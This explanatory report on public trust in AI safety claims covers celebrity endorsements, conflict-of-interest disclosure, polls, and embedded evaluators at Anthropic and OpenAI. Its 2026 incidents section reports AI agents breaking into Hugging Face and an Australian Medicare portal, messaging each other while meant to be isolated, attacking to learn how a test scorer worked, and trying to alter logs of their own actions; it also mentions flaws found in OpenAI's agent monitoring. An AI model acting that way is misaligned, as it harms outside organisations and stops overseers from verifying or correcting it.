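Critics also recruited famous people. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio signed it, and some signatories had also signed the letters of 2023. Other signatories included Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the political strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI.

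News coverage and politicians emphasized different signatories of the statement. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* lists the newsletter's own report under a headline that used celebrities to attract interest, naming Meghan, Bannon and the Pope's adviser but none of the scientists. The same issue quotes Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who endorsed the statement and relied on the scientists' authority when he asked policymakers to consider the danger "raised by these leading thinkers". Readers could easily credit the whole list with both the celebrities' appeal and the scientists' authority.

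The statement's two conditions help to separate them. Whether anyone can build superintelligence safely is a technical question, and Prince Harry's signature adds no evidence about it beyond whatever convinced him. The other condition is public acceptance, which he is as qualified as anyone else to speak about, though only for himself. Benanti teaches the ethics of technology, so he has expertise on what people may reasonably risk, but not on how likely a given machine is to escape control.

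Bannon and Rice agree about very little, so their signatures on the same text mostly rule out the explanation that worry about AI is just a sign of belonging to one political side. That helps a legislator who wants to know whether a bill could attract votes from both parties. It is much weaker evidence that the danger is real, because the same few scientists could have persuaded all the celebrities on the left and the right.

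A poll is better evidence of public concern than a list of signers. The institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults alongside the statement, and 64% of them said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. However, an advocate commissioned the poll and chose its wording, and most respondents had probably never thought about superintelligence before.

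Nothing suggests that the celebrities who signed on with the critics were paid, whereas OpenAI's appeared in advertising, which is a business arrangement. The signers are therefore more likely to be sincere, but a sincere celebrity who misunderstands the argument can mislead more people than a paid one whom nobody believes.

### What experiments on famous endorsers found

Johannes Knoll and Jörg Matthes combined 46 studies of celebrity endorsement, with 10,357 participants, in a 2017 meta-analysis. The most positive effect on people's attitudes was 0.90 standard deviations, for male actors who suited the product and endorsed it implicitly, for instance by appearing with it. The average person who saw such an endorsement liked the product more than about 82% of those who did not. The most negative effect was −0.96, for female models who explicitly recommended something that didn't suit them.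 Celebrity endorsements were also less effective than quality seals and awards.

This last finding suggests that a certificate persuades people better than a film star does, which should interest anyone designing an inspection regime for AI. But a certificate can also be worthless, and these studies measured only persuasion.

Most of them also tested products, and economists have a reason to expect safety claims to be different. In 1974 Phillip Nelson argued that expensive advertising can be informative even if it doesn't describe the product, because only the maker of a good product will earn the money back. For example, a celebrity campaign might cost $10 million and bring in customers who spend $4 million in the first month. If they like the product, they stay and eventually spend $40 million, but if they don't, they leave and the company loses $6 million. A company that knows its product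 is bad would not pay for the campaign, so viewers can treat the campaign itself as some evidence that the product is good.

The argument fails for hidden risks. Customers can't tell from using a chatbot whether it carries a small chance of catastrophe, so they stay and spend $40 million whether or not it does. A careful developer and a careless one can therefore both afford the footballer. His endorsement is reasonable evidence that ChatGPT is useful, but no evidence that OpenAI's safeguards work.

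Health campaigns are a closer comparison, since most people can't check whether a vaccine is safe. Vivi Alatas, Arun Chandrasekhar and colleagues persuaded 46 Indonesian celebrities and organisations, with 7.8 million Twitter followers between them, to let the researchers post messages about immunisation from their accounts at random times. Users were far more likely to like or share a message they could see a celebrity had written than a similar one without the celebrity's name. Citing a source made people less likely to share a message. The researchers found only suggestive evidence that the campaign changed what people believed about vaccines.

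If people behave the same way with AI, the versions of a safety claim that spread most will be those with a famous name and no reference to a test. The vaccine messages were true because the researchers based them on established medical knowledge, but no comparable knowledge exists for claims that AI does or does not pose a catastrophic risk. The 2018 experiment with Musk and Hawking can't isolate the speaker's effect, because it changed the message too.

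### Whether disclosing a conflict of interest helps

The usual remedy for paid speech is to require the speaker to disclose the payment. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this by asking people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar. The estimators saw the jar briefly and from a distance, and each got advice from another participant who had examined it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate. Others earned more if it was high, and in half of those cases the estimators learned of the adviser's incentive. The figures below are rounded averages.

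| What the adviser was paid for | Adviser's suggestion | Estimator's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate estimates | $16 | $14 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate by another $4. Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers who have warned their listeners feel freer to mislead them, and may also inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it. The estimators discounted it more, by about $6 instead of $3, but not enough to cancel the extra exaggeration. Estimators who knew about the conflict made larger errors and earned less than those who did not.

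People often give too little weight to a payment they know about. In a 1999 experiment by Maria Cronley and colleagues, people who were told that the model Cindy Crawford had received millions of dollars to advertise orange juice still tended to infer that she liked the juice.

Later work shows that the harm from disclosing a conflict of interest depends on the circumstances. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein reported in 2014 that when advisers could avoid a conflict, most did so if they would otherwise have to disclose it, and their advice improved. METR makes this kind of choice when it refuses payment from developers for its evaluations. In 2019 Sah found that disclosure could make advice less biased where it reminded advisers of a professional duty to put clients first, as in medicine, but tended to make it more biased where the norm was self-interest. AI safety does not yet have a profession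 with such a duty, although some evaluators act as if they were bound by one.

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain also found in 2013 that people sometimes follow advice more after a disclosure, even though they trust it less, because rejecting it would imply that the adviser is corrupt. This pressure weakened when a third party made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. Someone scrolling past a sponsored video is already deciding in private, so this pressure should rarely arise with influencers.

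The coin-jar result doesn't transfer neatly to them either. Labelling a post can't lead an influencer who is reading a prepared script to exaggerate further. Disclosure could have that effect on an executive or a staff communicator, who chooses the words. A company that has admitted its commercial interest near the front of a report might feel entitled to be a little more generous to itself in the rest, and readers who noticed the admission would probably not correct for it enough.

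## The 2026 security incidents and public distrust

In 2026, developers also had to disclose their own failures. In several tests, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) entered the computer systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. The public could then compare when a developer learned of a failure with when it disclosed it.

### Who disclosed the break-ins, and when

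Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was measuring their hacking skills. Hugging Face was the first to tell the public. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure, though nobody yet knew whose agents they were. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. On 20 July it connected them to the attack, and on 21 July it admitted responsibility (OpenAI, 2026).

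That first statement said OpenAI's security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was accurate but generous to OpenAI, because the team's alert came three days after Hugging Face published. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) drew on a talk OpenAI gave in August. By his account, the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told they had already been revoked.

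OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later disclosed that in late May, seven or eight weeks before the public admission, an OpenAI team had seen agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these events as warning signs that the company had missed or failed to act on.

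The Australian case took longer to become public. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI noticed the breach in August while searching past activity for misbehaviour, and told the government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 23 September and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had needed time for "validating and investigating the facts" and had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, which the portal doesn't hold.

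Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The fourth case in the table involved a test of Google's Gemini.

| Event | Developer knew | Disclosure | Delay after developer knew | Who spoke first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 1 day | Hugging Face |
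| OpenAI and the Medicare portal, June 2026 | August, day unknown | 10 September to the government, 23 September to the public | 10 to 40 days to the government, 23 to 53 days to the public | Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic and three organisations, from April 2026 | Not established | 30 July | Not established | Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini test | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

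OpenAI's one-day delay in July is weak evidence of candour, because Hugging Face had already published and was tracing the attack, so even a secretive company would have had reason to own up quickly. The Medicare case is a better test because nobody outside OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI may have taken longer to tell the Australian government than the 15 days California's law allows, although it isn't clear that the law would cover such a breach. The Australian government then took 13 days to tell the public, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra.

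Anthropic gets some credit for speaking first. But its announcement came nine days after OpenAI's and at least three months after the earliest tests. Outsiders don't know when Anthropic found out, so they can't tell whether the announcement was prompt.

Reassurances given during an investigation also go out of date. On 28 July, OpenAI said its review had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. In August, it found the Medicare breach. The July statement may still be true, since the Medicare files contained aggregate statistics, but a reader who took it to mean there were no other notable victims would have been wrong.

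### What the outside investigators added

On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the attack. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, published the 91-page *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Their report changed the public account of what the agents were trying to do.

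OpenAI had said in July that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. The investigators found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of contacting one another. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. They also tried to alter the records of their own actions. For anyone who relies on test results, this should be more worrying than the theft of an answer key, because developers and evaluators use such records to find out what a model did.

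According to the report, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Two details in Greenblatt (2026), a summary with the same title, make the story less alarming. He wrote that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer, and he estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, the only publicly available model involved, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. OpenAI's July statement had named that model first and given no proportions.

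OpenAI also reported in August that most of the agents already had the answers. This isn't independent confirmation, because OpenAI based its report partly on the investigators' findings.

The three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood, planned to spend only two days at OpenAI at the end of July. In their first draft, they questioned how the company had put together the data, and in their second, they noted that it was incomplete. After each draft, OpenAI invited them back for two days and gave them more data, which they said greatly strengthened the report. In total, they had six days on site to review more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts. To read just the transcripts in that time, each person would have had to read about 72 a day. Instead, they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable". Mother Jones, whose parent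 company is suing OpenAI over copyright, quotes Greenblatt as saying that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

OpenAI also limited the outside investigation to the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. The investigators did not assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and could not confirm it. The public therefore has outside evidence of how the agents behaved, but only OpenAI's account of why its staff didn't stop them sooner. That account is unflattering to the company, which is a reason to believe it, but it is incomplete. Forlini points out that it omits the instructions OpenAI gave the agents.

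Wijk and colleagues disclosed the terms of their investigation. OpenAI could redact anything non-public, but the investigators were free to describe the scope and terms of their work. They said that no unmarked redaction had removed anything important to their conclusions. They could quote thirty passages of the agents' reasoning, while their private report contained more than a hundred. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. After feedback from the company, they made edits, some of which changed the report's emphasis and tone. They also said they had worried that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this worry had affected some of their judgement calls but not their main conclusions.

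### Trust in companies and in their leaders

Several organisations polled Americans about AI before and after these incidents. Their questions sound alike but measure different things.

Anthropic sponsored the largest survey of trust in AI companies, which YouGov conducted online in late 2025. Anthropic (2026) reports that only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. This was the lowest figure for any institution listed, below the federal government and international bodies at 20% each. The survey also found wide support for regulation, a result in which Anthropic had an interest because it campaigns for mandatory independent testing. The 15% figure is more credible because it is unflattering to the sponsor, although respondents were rating AI companies as a group and not Anthropic in particular.

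Gallup and Bentley University ask more broadly whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly, which covers a bank with a chatbot as well as AI developers such as OpenAI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to do so.

In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of respondents said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Someone might distrust a chief executive but trust the company's engineers, or the reverse, so this figure doesn't measure trust in the companies. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm, as reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Respondents could have that worry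 even about a company they consider honest.

### Who Americans want to judge safety

Independent experts do well in polls that offer them as an option. In Anthropic's survey, 43% trusted them, nearly three times the share who trusted AI companies. An earlier survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group concerned with competition in technology, asked who should test AI systems for safety before release. People could choose more than one answer, and 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company, according to Vigers and Lall in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*.

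The ranking is less clear in polls with different options. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* asked in August who should monitor AI safety. A federal agency like the one that approves medicines got 23%, an industry coalition 18% and an international board of experts 13%, while 20% were unsure. The page attributes the 23% to daily AI users, but 29% of those users chose the industry coalition, so the 23% probably describes all respondents. Just Capital surveys the public about corporate behaviour and sells companies a product that compares their disclosures with public expectations, so it gains if companies believe that openness earns trust.

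In June, the polling firm Verasight asked whom people trusted more to determine whether a particular Anthropic model was safe. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 30% chose the US government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. In the same poll, 89% favoured independent review before the most powerful systems are deployed. The reported answers to that question range from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose" and add up to 100%, with no "not sure". Support for independent review is probably real, but the 89% must include many people who would have said they didn't know if they had been given that option.

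None of these polls asked people to name an independent expert. They also did not ask whether people would still consider an expert independent if the developer had chosen the expert's questions and redacted the report.

### Whether trust fell after the incidents

None of these polls asked the same question about developers before and after July 2026, which would be the best way to see whether the incidents reduced trust.

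| Poll | Sponsor | Dates | US respondents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic Public Record, by YouGov | Anthropic | 1 November to 11 December 2025 | 51,993, aged 16 and over |
| Verasight | Verasight | 18 to 19 June 2026 | 1,690 adults |
| Just Capital | Just Capital | 18 August 2026 | 1,000 adults, not a random sample |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Reuters | Four days to 20 September 2026 | 1,277 adults |
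| Quinnipiac | Quinnipiac University | 24 to 27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults |
| Bentley-Gallup | Bentley University and Gallup | Yearly, latest 2026 | Not stated |
| Gallup, reported by Vigers and Lall | Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | Not stated | Not stated |

Comparing polls that ask different questions can be misleading. In late 2025, 15% of respondents trusted AI companies. In September 2026, 74% distrusted the companies' leaders, so at most 26% could have trusted them. Someone who treated these as the same question could conclude that trust rose after the break-ins that summer.

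A few of the polls do repeat a question. Reuters/Ipsos has asked since March whether AI is having a negative impact on society. In September, 39% said it was, up from 36% in August and the highest share so far. Two polls with samples of about this size can differ by up to about 4 points through chance alone, so the rise may not be real. Both polls also came after OpenAI's admission in July, so the difference between them can't measure its effect.

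In Gallup's yearly series, trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, ending two years of improvement. The fall was largest among people under 30, from 30% to 20%. The share of all adults who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% over the same year, close to its 2023 level. These are the clearest signs that opinion worsened, but a yearly survey can't show in which month it changed. Gioino (2026) cited the results in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, published on 25 August, so they can't reflect the news about Medicare.

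The clearest change between two polls taken before and after July was in opposition to data centres. The share of Americans who would oppose one in their community rose from 65% in Quinnipiac's March poll to 72% in September, which is more than chance would normally produce. Claims Journal links the backlash to rising electricity prices.

Trust in developers was already very low before the incidents. Some evidence suggests that opinion of AI worsened during 2026, but none shows that the incidents caused this. Slovic's finding that bad news outweighs good suggests that trust would fall, but it started at 15%, so it couldn't fall very far. These surveys are all American, so they don't measure how Australians reacted to the Medicare breach.

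### Executives who warn of danger

In August 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a long post on X about why the public dislikes AI. He denied that warnings from him or other executives were to blame, and argued that the industry had not yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases. Gioino disagreed and contrasted Amodei with the airlines, which learned early to keep danger out of their advertising. By the 1930s, they avoided showing mountains, night flights or maintenance work because these might remind people of crashes. On this view, a company that keeps calling itself the safe one implies to customers that the product is dangerous.

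Gioino's main example is Pan Am, which ran a campaign in the 1980s to reassure passengers about security. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Pan Am had told people they were safe, whereas Amodei says his company's technology could be very dangerous, so the example is better evidence against unsupported safety claims than against warnings. Even if an airline never mentions crashes, passengers can still learn about the risk because public authorities investigate crashes and publish their findings.

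Anthropic's own survey partly supports Amodei's view. Curing diseases was the most common hope for AI, and 48% of respondents put it in their top three, so slow progress there could well disappoint them. The most common fear was job loss, at 64%, and people worried more about criminals, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue". If warnings about catastrophe were the main cause of public distrust, one might expect the fear of rogue AI to rank higher. This evidence is weak because executives have also warned about job losses, and the survey covered what people feared, not where those fears came from.

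Another group of critics thinks the warnings serve the companies' interests. Many Americans seem to agree, at least about the rules that companies propose. In June, 43% told Verasight that these rules were designed mainly to benefit the companies, 9% said mainly to protect the public, and 15% said both equally. In September, Amodei promised to slow development of the most advanced models, called for stricter safeguards and pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. The company filed to sell shares to the public the following month. A company already near the front would benefit from a slowdown that also bound its competitors, and a frank chief executive may appeal to investors.

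Amodei's defenders can answer that a company about to sell shares has every reason to play down the dangers of its product, which would make his warnings more believable. But the warnings may not harm the company much now. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of Americans thought slowing AI development would be good and only 13% thought it would be bad. In Just Capital's poll, 55% said a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models. In the experiments with the lawyer running for mayor, listeners discounted a speaker who told them what they wanted to hear, and by September an executive who called for caution was doing roughly that. Neither poll shows that Amodei was insincere, but they do mean that his words alone were weaker evidence than they would have been before an audience that wanted AI to go faster.

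In early September, a researcher publicly left Anthropic because he feared AI could be on a path to wiping out humanity. NDTV named him as Jacob Coxon and reported that he left before his equity vested. His sacrifice, like Kokotajlo's at OpenAI, is better evidence that he was sincere than that he was right.

Evan Hubinger, a scientist who still worked at Anthropic, echoed the warning and put the chance of such an outcome at more than 10% within the next decade. He had given nothing up, and Anthropic's public image already rests on taking such risks seriously. But he gave a number, and the 2023 extinction statement did not include one.

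Employees also wrote a letter on pacing AI. Signers usually give up much less than people who resign, so signing is weaker evidence of how strongly any one person feels. But people who want to keep their jobs can still sign a letter, and their views are probably closer to those of colleagues who said nothing.

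## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let outsiders work inside Anthropic with roughly the access its own staff have. This was the first of three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted every leading developer to give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Embedded evaluators belong to an outside organisation but work inside the developer and use its internal systems. They would check in detail whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control".

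Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, replying on X, called evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would have them too. Within days, OpenAI added that evaluators should have "editorial independence" but that both sides should agree on scope and access before testing began.

On 29 September, President Trump hosted AI executives, including the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, for the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". The accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Reuters noted that it has no rules for conducting the reviews.

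A developer could therefore satisfy the accord by hiring one firm to run a short test that the developer had designed. Amodei asked for much more in his proposal, and *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic's own pledge as permanent access.

### The October negotiations

Evaluators had worked at OpenAI under tight restrictions earlier in the year. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices OpenAI issued them never left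 the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not reveal where OpenAI had redacted it.

In October, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had again sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said that by 8 October Anthropic's position seemed to have softened in talks with some evaluators.

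Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

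In these replies, the companies narrow the claim but don't quite deny it. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI ruled out approving whole reports, but it may not need that power if it can redact anything it considers confidential.

The companies said they needed some control because embedded staff might take trade secrets to a competitor, a reasonable worry when the same few organisations work for several developers. One of Reuters' sources said the parties had discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both measures would make the evaluations worse, because employees are less likely to admit a problem with a colleague watching, and an evaluator who sees only one company cannot compare it with others. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff,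 according to CNBC, so it could not easily set up a separate team for every developer.

Evaluators had published their own minimum conditions in September, in a letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

### What each evaluator agreed to

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to its internal systems. It also described three tiers of access for evaluators. The table combines accounts from Reuters and CNA. "Not reported" marks terms found in neither the press coverage nor the quoted announcements.

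| Anthropic | SecureBio (first tier) | Second tier (no evaluator named) | METR (third tier) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the evaluator | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays | Not reported | Not reported | METR's donors |
| Duration | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Open to the evaluator | Narrow investigations, currently of the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | More information than in the first tier | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can use, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture |
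| Private staff interviews | Not reported | Not reported | METR proposed them, outcome not reported |
| Anthropic must approve publication | Yes | No | No |
| Grounds for redaction | Not reported | Not reported | Limited areas, such as customer data, privileged information and some details of model architecture |
| Right to contest redactions | Not reported | Yes, in public | Yes, in public, without revealing what Anthropic removed |

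METR's terms come close to what Amodei promised. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, though it still had a veto over METR's review of Anthropic's risk report that same month. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval to publish, so Amodei's phrase "without editorial control" does not yet apply to it. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the current review.

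In September, Anthropic named Faculty, which is owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic is paying Faculty directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. It also cites an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody should be an embedded evaluator at a company with which they have other significant business. If Faculty published something damaging, Accenture could therefore lose other business with Anthropic as well as the evaluation contract. Anthropic said there was no settled system for funding evaluators and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Reports do not place Faculty in any of the three tiers.

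OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research and METR had already tested models for developers. Transluce also evaluates AI systems, and Goodfire studies what happens inside them. The terms below come mainly from the announcements that thezvi quotes, with details from Mother Jones and from WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

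| OpenAI | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce | Goodfire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the evaluator | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who pays | METR's donors | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Duration | Not reported | Four months | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Not reported |
| Open to the evaluator | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Selected models, OpenAI's alignment tests and their results, safety documents | The internal workings of models during training |
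| Private staff interviews | Not reported | Approved staff only, unless OpenAI is told first | Approved researchers only | Not reported |
| OpenAI must approve publication | Not reported | Only for information from staff that Apollo cannot establish itself | No results about models used only inside OpenAI | Not reported |
| Grounds for redaction | Confidential information | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information |
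| Right to contest redactions | Not reported | Can explain how they affect its conclusions | Not reported | Not reported |

According to Mother Jones, OpenAI also approves the individual members of many of the teams. Even so, Apollo's redaction terms are a clear improvement on those of the summer pilot, under which evaluators could not reveal that OpenAI had removed anything.

Under an unusual rule, Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless it finds independent evidence or OpenAI formally confirms the claim. If an engineer says that a monitoring tool was switched off for a week, for example, the tool's logs could serve as that evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing one employee's mistake as fact. It also gives OpenAI a say over any claim that only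 its staff can support, and those may be the claims for which evaluators most need to talk to staff.

### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise

Many safety researchers said these terms were not what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack. She asked people to imagine being an "employee" who may discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

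thezvi made a more basic objection, which is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This was the first job Amodei gave to embedded evaluators. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, including internal incidents. OpenAI instead agreed to an assessment of its largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which models learn from rewards. The company acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities.

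Goodfire's work looks more like help with OpenAI's research than a check on it. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The report is some evidence that Goodfire won't simply do whatever OpenAI wants.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said the evaluators were getting "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use. Thezvi welcomed the agreements as valuable, voluntary work with credible partners, but said they didn't meet Altman's commitment.

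The critics are right about the access. An OpenAI safety employee would not need to notify the company before talking to a colleague about work. OpenAI has a better case that it meant these agreements as a first phase, since it had said in September that the parties should settle scope and access in advance. OpenAI had not provided employee-like access by November, but Altman had given no date for it, so the promise was not yet broken. Without a deadline, outsiders can't easily say when the company has failed.

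OpenAI said in its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, that the agreements supported its commitments under the White House accord. That is plausible because the accord requires so little. thezvi was troubled that OpenAI did not also mention Altman's pledge, and took this as a sign that the company was retreating to the accord's weaker commitments.

### The three dismissed researchers

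Around the beginning of October, while the companies were negotiating with evaluators, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation.

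Two of the three linked their dismissal to their contact with evaluators. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but did not tell him what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

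Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She wrote that she had once needed the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation found that all three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that the company had never dismissed anyone for that. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It declined to discuss the details publicly, as employers usually do. METR, which presumably knows what Korbak told it, also declined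 to comment.

Both accounts of the conversations with evaluators could be accurate. Korbak may have told METR something he considered part of the job and OpenAI considered confidential. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before he shared it. An outsider would need to see the material and the rules that applied when they shared it to judge who was right, but no one has published either.

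The dismissals could make evaluations less informative even if they were justified. Employees who know that two colleagues lost their jobs after talking to evaluators, but not exactly what they did wrong, will probably say less than the rules allow. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones, though this account is second-hand and comes from one side of the dispute. OpenAI could reduce the fear without discussing individual cases by publishing its rules on what staff may tell evaluators.

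All three had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR about six weeks later, so the worst of this did not happen. Korbak was still not reassured, and when OpenAI announced its terms in November, he called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

### What one favourable report is worth

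Readers of a favourable evaluation also need to know whether the company could have withheld an unfavourable one. Suppose that three evaluators independently assess the same safety claim, and each approves 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. The public initially gives the claim a 50% chance of being true. These numbers are illustrative, like those for the careful checker earlier.

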